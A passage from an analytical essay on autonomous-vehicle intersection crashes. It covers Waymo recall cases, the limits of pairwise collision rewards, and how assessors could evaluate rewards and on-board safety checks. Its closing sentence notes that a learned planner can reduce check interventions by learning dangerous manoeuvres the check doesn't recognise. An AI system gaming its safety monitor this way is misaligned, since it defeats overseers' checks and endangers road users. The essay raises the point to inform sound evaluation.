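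Jang also found that automated cars are often standing still when another vehicle hits them. In crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the automated car was stationary in 20 percent of cases, against 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42 and 5 percent. A stationary car might have been waiting correctly, or it might have braked to a halt inside the conflict zone when it should have driven on. The percentages don't distinguish between these cases, but the difference matters for the design of a fallback.

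Blame is hard to judge because the companies write the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues considered the automated vehicle a likely or possible main contributor in only 6 of 45 reportable T-bone and angle crashes across all companies. But Jang found that descriptions can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes where the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, a language model identified it as the striking car from the text only 7 times. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the same kind of text.

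Most of the experiments in earlier sections took place at crossings without traffic lights. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) examined 199 autonomous-vehicle crashes in intersection areas and found that 68 percent were at traffic lights and 25 percent at stop signs. A good record at unsignalled crossings therefore doesn't show how a policy handles most of the intersection situations in which these cars crash. The figures don't mean that lights are more dangerous, because city streets have many of them.

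### Failures that crash counts leave out

A car can drive dangerously for months without a collision. Two federal cases from November 2026 concern cars that moved when they should have remained stopped.

Waymo recalled its fleet because the cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and reports a second recall covering cars that had entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first problem as one of "intersections with manual traffic control", according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record), which also cites a report that a software update was already in place.

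Neither account identifies which part of the system failed. The cars may have misread the officer's gesture, which would be a perception fault, or read it correctly but followed a green light instead, which would be a planning fault. A mistaken answer from a remote assistant could also have caused the failure. "Failed to stay stopped" suggests that the cars stopped at first, which makes it less likely that they failed to detect the officer at all, but that is a guess from the wording.

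In the second case, Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms out. NHTSA is examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and reported no collisions. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully deployed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

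Nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry, so more incidents could have accumulated even at a lower rate. To tell whether the fix helped, NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped buses before and after it. Any continuing violations show that the fix was incomplete. The published summaries do not specify whether perception, prediction, planning or remote support was at fault.

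A pairwise collision reward would not have prevented either problem. A car that passes a stopped bus with a metre to spare can receive a reward of 0 for that pair throughout. The danger is that a child, who is not yet in any pair, steps out from behind the bus. A description of two vehicles' positions, speeds and routes also leaves out an officer's raised hand. In Li and Czarnecki's ranking, both cases belong to the traffic rules, which is one reason to keep the traffic-rule objective separate from safety.

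Teoh and colleagues mention an open National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. They do not give a cause or say whether the collision happened at an intersection.

In a 2023 crash that preceded the end of Cruise's driverless service, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian along the road. The crash is an extreme example of the problem that third parties pose for rewards defined on pairs. Considered alone, the Cruise car and the pedestrian might have looked harmless until the other vehicle changed the pedestrian's path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully, which shows how much the federal data depend on what companies choose to report.

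### Rewards and on-board checks in deployed cars

None of these crash comparisons shows how a car learned to drive. According to its data hub, Waymo tests each candidate version of its software against acceptance criteria before approving it, and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a formal argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Waymo does not state there whether the planner was trained by reinforcement learning, how large any collision penalty was, or whether a separate onboard component can veto a planned path.

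This isn't evidence that the cars lack these things, because the hub is about crash outcomes. But it means we can't count the 96 percent reduction as a success for collision rewards, pairwise or otherwise, or the recalls as a failure of them.

By contrast, Isele and colleagues published both their reward and their action mask, and ran the trained policy on a real car at a T-junction. But that demonstration was far too short to measure a crash rate. No system therefore has both a published design and a substantial road record.

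Even if a company describes a reward in a research paper, its cars may use a different version on the road. Waymo's crash data also combine many software releases, and the company says that dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. At a rate of one injury crash at an intersection per 18 million miles, a release that drove 10 million miles would probably have none, even if it was no safer than the others.

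Even a perfect crash record for a single software release would reflect the whole vehicle and the service around it. Alcohol can't impair Waymo's driving system, and its cars aim to keep to the speed limit and have sensors that cover every direction at once. Remote staff can give the cars extra information in confusing situations. Any of these could reduce crashes at intersections even if the reward were no better.

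An on-board filter makes the reward even harder to evaluate. Suppose one policy chooses a collision course on 1 crossing in 1,000, and its filter stops 99 percent of those choices. Another policy chooses one on 1 crossing in 50,000, and its filter stops only half. Both cars crash once in 100,000 crossings, although the first policy chooses a collision course 50 times as often.

### Disclosure that would make the record informative

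Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, location and type of operation. They also want crash reports to record whether software, a person on board or a remote operator was controlling the vehicle just before impact. These data would allow fair comparisons between companies. NHTSA (2026) has already had analysts classify 1,493 crashes by type, location and right of way, though it makes no safety claims from the results.

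To judge a reward, an assessor would also need the company to publish the reward's terms and weights, how it combines several vehicles, and which software release used it. The company would have to count intersections crossed as well as miles driven, with separate counts for left turns and for junctions with and without lights. If the car has an on-board check, its log should record how often the check overrode the planner and the action the planner had chosen.

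The best evidence would come from randomly assigning one of two rewards to otherwise identical cars, after both versions had passed the same safety tests. Crashes are too rare to be a practical measure in such a trial. If one reward halved Waymo's present rate of injury crashes at intersections, each version would have to drive roughly half a billion miles before the difference was clear.

An assessor could compare the two planners much sooner by counting interventions by the on-board check. If the check overruled one planner on 1 crossing in 1,000 and the other on 1 in 2,000, then 100,000 crossings with each would produce about 100 interventions against 50, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both planners would need the same check with the same settings. The assessor would also have to review the manoeuvres that the check allowed, since a planner can reduce its interventions by learning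 dangerous manoeuvres that the check doesn't recognise.
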